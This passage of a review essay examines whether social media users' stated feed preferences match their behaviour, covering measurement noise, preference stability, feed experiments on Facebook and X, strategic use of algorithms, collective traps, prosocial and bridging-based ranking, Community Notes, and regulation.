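The third explanation, that people answer to look good, may also explain Khambatta and colleagues' results. Their "ideal" model favoured personal finance tips over a celebrity paternity scandal, and most people know which of these they are supposed to find worthwhile. The willingness to pay was hypothetical, and the one real choice in the table, whether to read the article, showed the opposite preference.

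The last explanation is measurement noise. If someone gives slightly careless answers and clicks on things by accident, the two records will disagree even if she wants exactly what she says she wants. Statisticians express this as:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of answers × reliability of behaviour)

Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. If it is 0.6 for answers and 0.4 for behaviour (invented figures), the measured correlation between the two will be only 0.49, even if they agree perfectly apart from measurement error. Behaviour can be very noisy. Chang and colleagues point out that someone who leaves a video early may have disliked it, quickly got what she needed, or been looking for something else.

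In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, an audit of a news app in the first half of 2026, Park (2026) compared the topics that 698 users said they were interested in with the articles they opened. The topic a user opened most was on that user's list 77% of the time. When Park gave each user somebody else's list, the figure was still 62%, probably because 69% of all clicks were on a single topic.

Park also measured the overlap between the topics each user listed and the three they clicked most. A user who lists politics, sport and technology but mostly opens sport, crime and weather has an overlap of 0.2, because the two lists share one topic out of five. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the swapped lists. But it was 0.31 among users with at least ten clicks, and those who seemed to depart most from their stated interests had typically opened only two articles. The app's placement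 of articles also mattered, since 65% of clicks came through its headline sections.

Random error can explain why users' statements and behaviour agree only weakly, but it should cancel out over many people. It can't easily explain why users rated the engagement feed's political tweets below the chronological feed's, or why 89% of people given a way to limit their own use took it. Those results need a systematic cause. For time spent, the most likely cause seems to be limited self-control. For choices between posts, the mismatch between questions deserves more attention than it usually gets, because almost every study compares a general wish with a particular click.

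### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. It would need users whom nobody had screened for a gap, randomly assigned to different questions about their own feeds. For prank clips, the results might look like this (all figures are invented):

| What the researchers measure | Share of prank clips | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
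| Answer to "What would your ideal feed contain?" | 10% | |
| Same question, but the answer determines the person's feed | 14% | Less reason to give an answer that looks good |
| Question about this evening only, and the answer still counts | 19% | The question now matches the behaviour |
| What people watch this evening if they are free to choose | 30% | Weak self-control |

Of the 20-point gap, 4 points would come from wanting to look good, 5 from the question and 11 from self-control. The self-control figure needs a further check, because people may have been in a sillier mood than they expected. The researchers could show people what they had watched and let them choose again for the next evening. If they still chose 19%, self-control would be the better explanation. Asking some questions twice and recording several evenings would show how much of each person's gap was noise.

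In a registered trial, *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, Solheim and Wang (2026) plan to ask at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26 how much they would pay to keep certain kinds of video, such as weight-loss content, out of a feed. The researchers will act on a small share of the answers, which gives participants a reason to answer truthfully. Participants will then spend ten minutes with a stream of up to 40 TikTok videos, which they can skip or replay. If a woman says she would pay to avoid weight-loss videos but watches them to the end when they appear, her answer probably wasn't just an attempt to look good. The trial has not posted any results.

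The other trial, *Curating your Feed* (Gauthier, 2026), was registered in July. It teaches a random group of Instagram users aged 18 to 35 to use two of the app's curation tools and measures what they consume about six weeks later. If their feeds move towards what they said they wanted and stay there, then part of the gap existed because people didn't know how to change the settings, a more ordinary cause than any of the four.

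## Whether users' answers are stable and whether feeds change them

A user might tell a video app on Monday that she wants fewer prank clips, and on Friday that she is happy with the number she gets. She may have no firm view, so that her answer varies from day to day whatever she watches, or the feed may have changed her mind. People often conflate these explanations, but they call for different remedies. A platform can average out random variation by asking more often or asking more people. Averaging doesn't remove the feed's influence, because a feed that makes everyone fonder of prank clips shifts the average too.

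A feed can also cause someone to give the same answer every time, so a platform can't rule out that it produced its users' answers just by showing that they are stable.

### The same question, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each question described two fictional patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 questions, including six that appeared every time. The researchers had chosen three of the six to be easy and three to divide opinion. In one hard case, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years and work longer hours afterwards, but had waited only three years and was obese.

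In the main study, the 52 people analysed saw each repeated question twice per session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled. Stability is the percentage of times a person picked the patient they picked more often, so it can't fall below 50%.

| | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy cases | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
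| First hard case | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second hard case | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third hard case | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People departed from their usual choice in 12% to 14% of their answers to the hard cases. Only five of the 52 people were consistent on all six. In a smaller study of 19 people, answers to the one case that really divided opinion had a stability of 89.7%.

These percentages are higher than the agreement a researcher would find by asking the same question twice. Someone who picks the same patient 17 times out of 20 is 85% stable, but two of her answers picked at random would differ 27% of the time.

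Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. In the second hard case, they took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the others. When asked to confirm their choice, they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. They mostly changed their minds on close calls, when the weights inferred from their other answers gave the two patients similar scores.

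This is a problem when learning a ranking rule from comparisons, because close calls reveal the most about how a person makes trade-offs. It doesn't refute the method, since the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will waver when two scores are close. But Flanigan and Si note that apparent inconsistency may also come from conflicting priorities or from aims that a single comparison can't express, and the model treats all of this as noise.

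Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and checked how often the models agreed about new pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of two different people. This comparison somewhat understates how consistent people are between sessions, because the models of different people used answers from all their sessions, while each single-session model had at most 60 answers to learn from. Even for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule without error, single-session models agreed only 89% of the time.

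The researchers conclude from the gap between 80% and 89% that the way people decide changes from one session to the next. That may be right, but the simulated person never wavered on close calls, and people who sometimes do would fall short of 89% even if their priorities stayed constant.

The participants were mostly American and had no stake in the outcome. Only 35% of those recruited for the main study answered every question, so the results may describe unusually patient people. Choices about kidneys may also differ in stability from choices between videos. The closest evidence on the stability of video choices comes from film ratings.

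### Re-rating films

*I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) found that people rate the same item differently on different occasions. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003) studied users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Those who rated a film again were consistent 60% of the time, according to a University of Michigan lecture on the study. In an experiment reported in *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017), people rated film trailers several times. 35% gave the same rating every time, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more.

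If people's ratings vary like this, even a perfect model of their tastes will make errors. Researchers call the lowest achievable error the magic barrier. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive it by treating each rating as the person's average rating of that film plus random noise. The best possible model predicts the average every time, which leaves only the noise:

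lowest possible error = √(average variance of the noise)

Suppose a user gives a certain film a 6, a 7 or an 8, each a third of the time. The best prediction is 7, which is off by one point in two cases out of three. The average squared error is 2/3, and its square root is 0.82. A model that always predicts 7.3 has an error of √(0.67 + 0.09) = 0.87. Its prediction is 0.3 points too high, but because the user's ratings vary so much, its error is only about 6% larger. If another model had an error of 0.75 on some set of ratings, it would have fitted the random variation in that set rather than learned more about the user.

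The same limit applies to comparisons. If a person makes her usual choice 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that choice will match 86% of her new answers. The learned models in the food-donation project matched 83% on average. If its participants were as inconsistent as people were on the hard kidney cases, a better model could have improved on this only slightly, though many of their questions were probably easier.

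Noise also makes it hard to tell which of two good recommenders is better. When Jasberg and Sizov scored three recommenders against each round of trailer ratings, their ranking changed between rounds. One of the three was by definition the best possible recommender, yet it sometimes came last. A company that chooses a recommender from a single test like this may choose one that won by chance.

To estimate the barrier on a real service, Said and Bellogín compared 6,299 second ratings from 306 users of Moviepilot, a German film site, with the same users' original ratings. With only two ratings per film, their formula gives half the true variance on average, so it underestimates the barrier by about 30%. It also counts any real change of taste between the two ratings as noise, which pushes the estimate up. A platform that wants to measure noise in users' answers should therefore repeat the question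 soon, before tastes change.

Some users are much more predictable than others. Said and Bellogín found that people who give similar ratings to films with similar features tend to change their ratings less when they rate the same film again. A platform could use this consistency to estimate whose answers are reliable, without asking everyone twice.

### When the screen suggests the answer

In the MovieLens study, people became more consistent when the site showed them an accurate prediction of their rating. The site was partly supplying the answer, so a company might mistake this consistency for better data. Cosley and colleagues point out that ratings influenced by recommendations may be less useful for making recommendations to others.

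*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) tested this kind of influence, called anchoring, in three laboratory experiments, two of them with television programmes. ERIM's summary of the research, *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, reports that a displayed recommendation changed people's ratings even when they rated the product immediately after consuming it. It also changed how much they were willing to pay.

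A platform that learns from such ratings can overestimate its recommender's accuracy and skew its later predictions. In an invented example, a viewer would have given a programme a 6, but the screen shows a predicted rating of 8 and she answers 6.5. The prediction then seems to be off by 1.5 instead of 2. The recommender also learns from a rating half a point too high, which affects its predictions for people like her.

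*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) studied whether different ways of displaying ratings could reduce the distortion. The obvious precaution is to hide the prediction until the user has answered. A platform could also measure the effect directly by hiding the prediction from a random half of users and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

These experiments show that what is on the screen can change an answer given minutes later, but finding out whether it changes anyone's taste in television would require following people for much longer.

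### The large feed experiments

Around the 2020 American presidential election, researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports one of these studies, which had a sample of 23,377 adults. From 24 September to 23 December, people in the treatment group saw less content from sources that shared their politics. The researchers surveyed everyone up to five times, twice before the change and three times during it. In other studies in the series, researchers reduced reshared posts, removed political advertisements or restored the chronological feed.

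*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which reports a six-month test of alternative algorithms, also reviews these studies. According to that review, none of the changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other) or on the other political attitudes measured. This is good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months does little to their political attitudes. But the participants had already been using these platforms, so the studies couldn't show whether the algorithms had shaped their views earlier.

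Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment on X in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users (a figure from Nature Asia) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some users had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. They surveyed users before and after, and used a browser extension to record what appeared in users' feeds.

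*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved users' opinions to the right. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had little effect. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people said they supported.

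The researchers attribute the asymmetry to what people did while the algorithm was on. It showed them more conservative posts and fewer from traditional media, and they began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so they kept seeing the activists' posts. This would also help explain why the chronological feed made no difference to attitudes in the 2020 studies.

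The asymmetry may also arise because people who had been using the chronological feed differed from those already using the algorithmic feed, for example by being more interested in politics. Random assignment makes the comparison within each group fair but doesn't make the two groups alike. So the experiment can't show how the algorithm affected people already using it when they first started.

### Political attitudes are not feed preferences

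All of these experiments measured political attitudes, but the dispute about eliciting values concerns what people want from a feed. The two can change independently. A user might come to love prank clips without feeling any differently about Republicans, or change her mind about immigration and still want the same mix of news, jokes and posts from friends. So neither the null results from 2020 nor the results from X show whether feeds change what users want from them.

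The finding about follows comes closer, because a follow is a choice about what to see. X's ranking gives a predicted follow a positive weight, so the platform treats follows as a sign of value even though its own algorithm encourages them. The finding also means that a chronological feed doesn't reliably show what people wanted before the algorithm influenced them. The Twitter audit in the previous section used such a feed as its baseline, and users may have followed some of the accounts in it because of earlier recommendations. That makes the baseline harder to interpret, though it doesn't undermine what users said about the tweets they saw.

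Even so, people sometimes follow accounts to monitor opponents, and a follow takes no effort to maintain. Nobody asked the participants whether they still wanted these accounts in their feeds.

A more direct test would be to ask people what they want from a feed, change the feed, and ask again. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes experiments with YouTube recommendations that followed part of this design. Participants took a survey, and a week later the researchers randomly assigned each person a first video and a recommendation system. Participants watched five videos, choosing from the system's recommendations, and then took another survey. Changing the system altered which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their political attitudes.

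The paper describes the first result as an effect on "user demand". That is a generous reading, since people given different options will choose different things even if their tastes are the same. To show a change in demand, the researchers would have to offer everyone the same options afterwards and see whether the groups chose differently. Five videos is also a very short exposure, and the paper does not rule out long-term effects.

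### Behaviour as a message to the algorithm

Besides changing what people want, a recommender system can change what they do while their wants stay the same, because many people know that the system is learning from them.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* tested this with a purpose-built music player and 657 participants. Each participant had two five-minute sessions in which the player picked songs at random, so it didn't adapt to anyone. The researchers varied only what they told people. They told half to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they also told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest got no such information.

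People who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes gave an average of 11.7 of them, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it tracked listening time. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have used the session more to train the player than to enjoy the music.

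Because the researchers assigned people and songs at random, differences in taste can't explain these results. A wish to please the experimenters might explain some of them, since telling people that likes matter encourages them to press the like button. The researchers respond that the promise of recommendations also changed behaviour that no instruction had mentioned, such as clicks on the player's other controls. This is a convincing defence of the promise's effect, but a weaker one for the effect of the information about the algorithm. If people were using that information to get better recommendations, it should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. The researchers tested for this and found no strong evidence of it, which they call surprising.

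Afterwards, participants described what they do on their own apps. One had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they wanted more punk. Others avoid liking songs they enjoy, so as not to get dozens of similar ones, or use private browsing to keep a passing interest off their record. About 47% of the answers described clear attempts to steer an algorithm. That figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. (People aren't the only ones who answer the same question differently.)

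A like therefore depends on both what the user thinks of the song and what she thinks the system will do with her like. If her belief about the system changes, she may respond differently to the same song. This can mislead a company that compares two rankings in an A/B test. The data could look the same whether users press "like" more often under the new ranking because they enjoy it or because it is worse and they are trying hard to correct it.

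Strategic behaviour can still be informative. In Shirali's example, a music listener who skips a guilty pleasure is telling the system about her longer-term wishes, but the platform can't treat the skip as simply her reaction to the song. Switching to surveys doesn't remove the problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that people who can influence a system may misreport their preferences to get a better result.

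### How a platform could test its evidence

The easiest check is to ask again later. If a user makes her usual choice 86% of the time and her lapses are independent, the majority of three answers will match that choice 95% of the time. If answers six months apart differ no more than answers a week apart, her preference has probably not changed much. If they differ more, something has changed it, though not necessarily the feed. The platform should vary the wording or order, as the kidney study did, so that people don't simply repeat an answer they remember. But asking again can't show that a preference is independent of the feed, because a user who sees the same kind of feed all year may give the same answer all year because of it.

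Asking people after a break, or after some weeks on a different feed, can show whether a wish depends on constant exposure. If requests for prank clips halve after a month without them, the earlier requests were partly a result of seeing the clips so often. A different feed also lets people try things they had stopped expecting. The platform should choose at random who gets the break, because volunteers may already be unhappy with the feed. It should also wait for the novelty to wear off before asking. A preference that survives the break may still have come from the feed, since the follows on X outlasted the algorithm that had encouraged them.

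Platforms already have the data to compare new users with long-standing ones, but the result is easy to misread. If 40 of every 100 people who join like prank clips and all 40 stay, while half of the other 60 leave, the share who like prank clips rises from 40% to 57% without anyone's taste changing. People who joined five years ago may also have been different to begin with. Following the same people from the day they join, and continuing to survey those who leave, would avoid both problems, but it wouldn't separate the feed's influence from that of everything else in their lives over the same period.

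To do that, the platform has to randomise what people see before it asks what they want. It could assign 1,000 new users to a feed with many prank clips and another 1,000 to a feed with few, and ask each of them how many they would like in their next 20 videos. The averages might look like this (invented figures):

| | On joining | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Feed with many prank clips | 6 | 8 |
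| Feed with few prank clips | 6 | 5 |

One person's answer could easily vary by three videos from week to week, but such random variation would move an average over 1,000 people by only about a tenth of a video. The feeds therefore caused the gap of three between the groups. Three months seems a sensible minimum length, since Stray and colleagues estimate that users take about that long to respond to platform changes. Both groups should see the same neutral screen when they answer, and the analysis should include people who quit, or the problem with long-standing users will return.

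Using new users matters because the experiment on X found little effect from switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it. Even new users, though, will have picked up habits from other apps. An experiment on a few thousand people also can't capture what would happen if the whole platform changed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* notes about the 2020 studies that a ranking algorithm can also affect users indirectly, by changing what other people have a reason to post.

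The company would learn from the experiment how far its own choices can move users' answers. It still wouldn't know how many prank clips people really want, because a feed influenced the 5 as much as the 8, and a third feed would influence its users' answer too. If the two groups had ended up at 6.1 and 5.9, the company could cite its users' wishes with some confidence. With a gap of three, it would have to give some other reason for the feed it chose.

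## When users' wishes and social effects conflict

Even if a platform knew exactly what each user wanted from her own feed, and no earlier feed had shaped those wants, people would disagree about whether the platform should give it to her. Supporters argue that adults can choose what to read, and that a company that overrides them for society's sake must first decide what society should be like. Opponents reply that one person's feed affects other people. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preferences left readers with fewer tweets from the other political side, which may suit every reader and still be bad for the country.

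A platform can give each user the feed she wants and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose it has 1,000 users, and an angry political clip is worth 1 to anyone who watches it. Each viewing also makes public life slightly nastier, which leaves every user worse off by 0.002 (all figures are invented). Anyone who watches gains 0.998 on balance, so everyone wants the clip. A platform that perfectly satisfied each user's wishes for her own feed would therefore show it to all 1,000, and each of them would gain 1 and lose 1,000 × 0.002 = 2. Economists call the harm each viewing does to other people an externality.

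Defenders of preferences can answer that the platform knew too little about what users wanted. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues point out that a user may care only about getting good recommendations, or may also care about how the system treats others. If the platform had asked users what they wanted for others, it would have learned that all 1,000 would rather nobody saw the clip. This is a fair reply, but such preferences are hard to observe. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) argues that social values rarely show up as separate choices that a recommender can record. For example, no feed lets a user remove a clip from everyone's screen. Even complete knowledge of users' preferences wouldn't settle what to do when users disagree, or how much to count people who don't use the platform.

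### Leaving alone and leaving together

The clearest evidence that people have such hidden preferences comes from economics. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied products that people use because others do, although they would prefer that the product didn't exist. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, who answered three questions about TikTok and Instagram:

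1. How much would we have to pay you to deactivate your account for four weeks, if everyone else carries on as usual?
2. How much would we have to pay you if we also ask the other participants at your university to deactivate?
3. How much would you pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at your university, including you, to deactivate?

Students had a reason to answer the first question honestly because real money was at stake. The experimenters said they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. A student who needed $50 but claimed to need $70 could therefore miss an offer of $60.

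| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If she leaves alone | $55 | $47 |
| If others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| If all participants leave (users' answers) | −$24 | −$6 |
| If all participants leave (non-users included) | −$43 | −$9 |

A negative figure means that students would pay to have the platform switched off. If a campus without TikTok is valued at zero, the average user values a campus where everyone uses it at −$24. If she alone left, she would be another $55 worse off, at −$79, so she stays.

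A question about someone's own feed therefore misses this preference, because it takes everyone else's behaviour as given. The first question does the same, and about 90% of users put a positive value on access in that case. A student could truthfully say that most videos were worth her time, come back every day, and still want TikTok gone from her campus. She need not lack self-control, since sound reasoning by the reflective system 2 in Kleinberg and colleagues' model could still lead her to open the app. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

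The students' answers aren't fully consistent. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on it in the third question, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. A month's break among classmates is different from abolishing an app, but the gap for TikTok is large enough to make the −$24 a rough guide at best. Students may also fear missing out more than older people do. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a stake in the idea. However, only 5% of students preferred a world without Maps, the comparison app, so they weren't just objecting to phone apps in general.

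The experiment was about whether a platform should exist, not how it should rank posts. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a company can raise demand by making it worse to be absent, and that feeds and notifications may favour whatever people most fear missing, but they didn't test this. If so, a company that uses A/B tests to maximise return visits would choose the ranking that makes staying away worse for users.

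### Five feeds with a social aim

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested what happens when a feed pursues a social aim directly. Stray and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Their 9,386 participants had a browser extension that intercepted posts on Facebook, Reddit and X and could reorder, remove or add some before they appeared. For six months from September 2024, a period that included the American presidential election, each person had either the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives:

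| Algorithm | What it did | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defied expectations of each party | Not significant |
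| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should find valuable | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from reliable, politically varied sources | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across the five algorithms combined, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, about as much as it has typically widened in two and a half years. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one result at the usual 5% level could be due to chance. But the estimated effect was a reduction for all five algorithms, and an earlier ten-day experiment on X found a similar fall of 2.1 degrees. The new feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

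Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. A company could probably tolerate these changes of 12 to 22 seconds. Users' reports of good experiences also fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations. This measure was based on questions about meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting content, and content that was bad for the world.

So the average feed made people slightly less hostile but their time online slightly worse, and a platform would have to weigh one effect against the other. The results for individual algorithms are more encouraging. "Add News" lowered the experience measure by 0.068, while "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarization almost as much as "Add News" did, with no significant loss of good experiences. Unless the study was too small to detect a sizeable loss, a platform that cares about both outcomes should prefer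 the second algorithm, almost regardless of how it weighs them.

Users chose none of these aims. Expert judges picked three algorithms from a competition among researchers, and Stray and colleagues chose the other two. Google Jigsaw provided some funding and built the classifiers for those two. Participants agreed to take part, but nobody asked whether they wanted to feel warmer towards the other party. During an election, some might have said their hostility was justified.

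The participants were also an unusual group. The researchers contacted over 250,000 people, and only 3.7% of those who completed the screening joined the sample. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The final survey received 3,739 responses, though people dropped out at similar rates from every group. The extension couldn't change what participants saw on their phones, which probably made the effects look smaller.

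### Individual wishes within social limits

One way to handle the conflict is to serve individual users within limits. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a recommender that treats diversity as a constraint. It selects items that introduce a new viewpoint but otherwise match the user's tastes. This loses less engagement than mixing in random items.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a user's ten best posts are worth 8 each to her on average, and the weakest three are worth 7 each. The platform requires that three posts from another viewpoint replace those three. If it finds three that are worth 6 each to her, the average falls only to 7.7, while three random posts worth 3 each would lower it to 6.8.

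This approach lets people choose most of what they read, and a published limit is easy to check. But it is hard to choose a limit that does any good. *Bridging Systems*, a 2023 paper discussed below, warns that showing people posts from their opponents indiscriminately may worsen relations. Supporters should therefore change their minds about a particular limit if a long trial shows that users dislike it and it has no social benefit. Opponents of limits should reconsider if the benefit is clear and users barely notice what they lose.

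### Asking people as users and as citizens

Somebody may drive to work every day and still vote for a petrol tax to pay for buses. Her choices can be consistent because she is answering two different questions. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argues in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* that not all political questions are economic, and his work distinguishes what people want as consumers from what they judge right as citizens. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies a similar idea to the internet. In a passage quoted in Metapsychology's review of *Republic.com 2.0*, he says we should judge communications technologies by "how they affect us as citizens".

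A platform could ask people as users what they would like in their feed this evening, and ask them as citizens what rule should apply to everyone's feed, including their own. The second question would suit an assembly or a deliberative poll.

People seem to have views on the second question. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* reports a survey of 511 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. They thought that divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation tend to spread widely but shouldn't, and that accurate, nuanced and educational posts should spread widely but don't. Most participants agreed, and their politics made little difference.

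The best reason to ask users separately what they want for themselves and what they want for society is that a wish to relax tonight then isn't mistaken for an opinion about what the whole country should watch. But people can tell a researcher that nuance should go viral without giving anything up, and those who agree that misinformation shouldn't spread may disagree about which posts are misinformation. The platform also still has to decide what to do when the two answers conflict.

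In a useful test, participants would choose a rule as citizens, knowing that it would govern their own feeds for three months, and then say whether they wanted to keep it. If most abandoned it, supporters of this approach should suspect that participants had answered mainly to sound good. If most kept it even though they spent less time on the app, it would be hard to argue that their clicks had reflected everything they wanted.

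### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking promotes content that people on both sides of a divide value. Ovadya set out the idea in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Belfer Center, 2022). In *Bridging Systems* (2023), he and Luke Thorburn define the goal as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides. They want to make disagreements more productive, not to get everyone to agree.

The simplest version, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement, ranks each item by its approval in the group that likes it least. With two equally large groups and invented figures:

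| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a conservative senator | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Report on flood defences | 50% | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Cat video | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The attack has higher average approval than the report but much lower minimum approval. The cat video ranks first on both measures. *Bridging Systems* acknowledges the risk that bridging may mostly promote harmless content that nobody minds, as it would in this example.

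X already uses bridging for Community Notes, in which users write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Until February 2022, it displayed notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. It now fits this formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the baseline, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and the f's are the positions of the rater and the note on a line from one camp to the other. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for its position on that line. In the version introduced in 2022, iₙ had to reach 0.40.

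Suppose nine raters from one camp call a note helpful (1) and one from the other camp calls it unhelpful (0). With μ at 0.3, equally generous raters and the camps at 1 and −1, the formula fits these ratings exactly if iₙ is 0.2 and fₙ is 0.5. The old rule would have displayed this note, with 90% approval, but the new one doesn't. If a second note wins over four out of five raters in each camp, its iₙ is 0.5, so it appears, although its 80% approval would have failed before. (The real system also adjusts for how few ratings a note has.)

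*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after X's switch. Afterward, contributors divided less cleanly into two opposing camps, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators rated the later notes as more helpful on average, though the difference could have been due to chance. Because X switched everyone at once, other changes at the platform might also explain these results.

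Bridging's best feature is that it needs no official view of which opinions are good, but someone still has to decide which divide to bridge. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide besides left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that were also uncontroversial on the second divide, but only 11.7% of those that were most divisive on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been poor, but the system can't detect agreement across a divide it doesn't measure.

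True statements can also divide people. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) cites a finding that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never won enough agreement to appear. And the two sides may agree on something ugly, such as prejudice against a minority.

There is less evidence from feeds than from notes. Diverse Approval, the algorithm in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that comes closest to this idea, had no significant effect on polarization by itself. It also relied on a language model's predictions of what average Republicans and Democrats would value, which the researchers hadn't systematically checked. A trial with real approval from both sides would be more informative. It would weaken the case for the idea if it filled feeds with cat videos or buried accurate reporting, and strengthen the case if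 hostility fell without either happening.

### Leaving the limits to law

Some people think platforms should serve their users and legislators should decide what society can't tolerate. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* summarises Sunstein's argument that a democratic government shouldn't base its decisions on private preferences alone, and may sometimes override what people choose as consumers. Legislators can be voted out, unlike the head of a ranking team. A law also binds every competitor, so no company loses users by acting first. *Bridging Systems* predicts that bridging will be hardest to maintain when platforms are competing for attention.

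Free speech is the main obstacle, at least in the United States. According to *Pluralism and Listeners’ Choices Online*, American free speech law regularly defers to what listeners choose to hear, which makes it hard to require a feed that users don't want. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that governments would need much better evidence of harm from filter bubbles to justify acting on them, and that private moderators rather than officials should regulate speech on social media.

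Laws about design may be easier to defend than laws about content. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that regulators look at features that mainly make life worse for non-users, such as TikTok hiding comments from people without an account. They also suggest looking at how many notifications an app sends by default. They think a modest tax on use could help, but doubt that a ban for adults makes sense, because many students in their experiment wanted to keep the platforms.

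Supporters and opponents of such laws could learn most from an experiment that changes an app for whole communities. Researchers could give students at some randomly chosen universities a version with fewer notifications and a feed that doesn't play on the fear of missing out, leave the app unchanged at other universities, and survey both users and non-users. If non-users were no better off where the app had changed, the case for regulating these features would be much weaker. If they were clearly better off, it would be hard to argue that only each user's own preferences matter.
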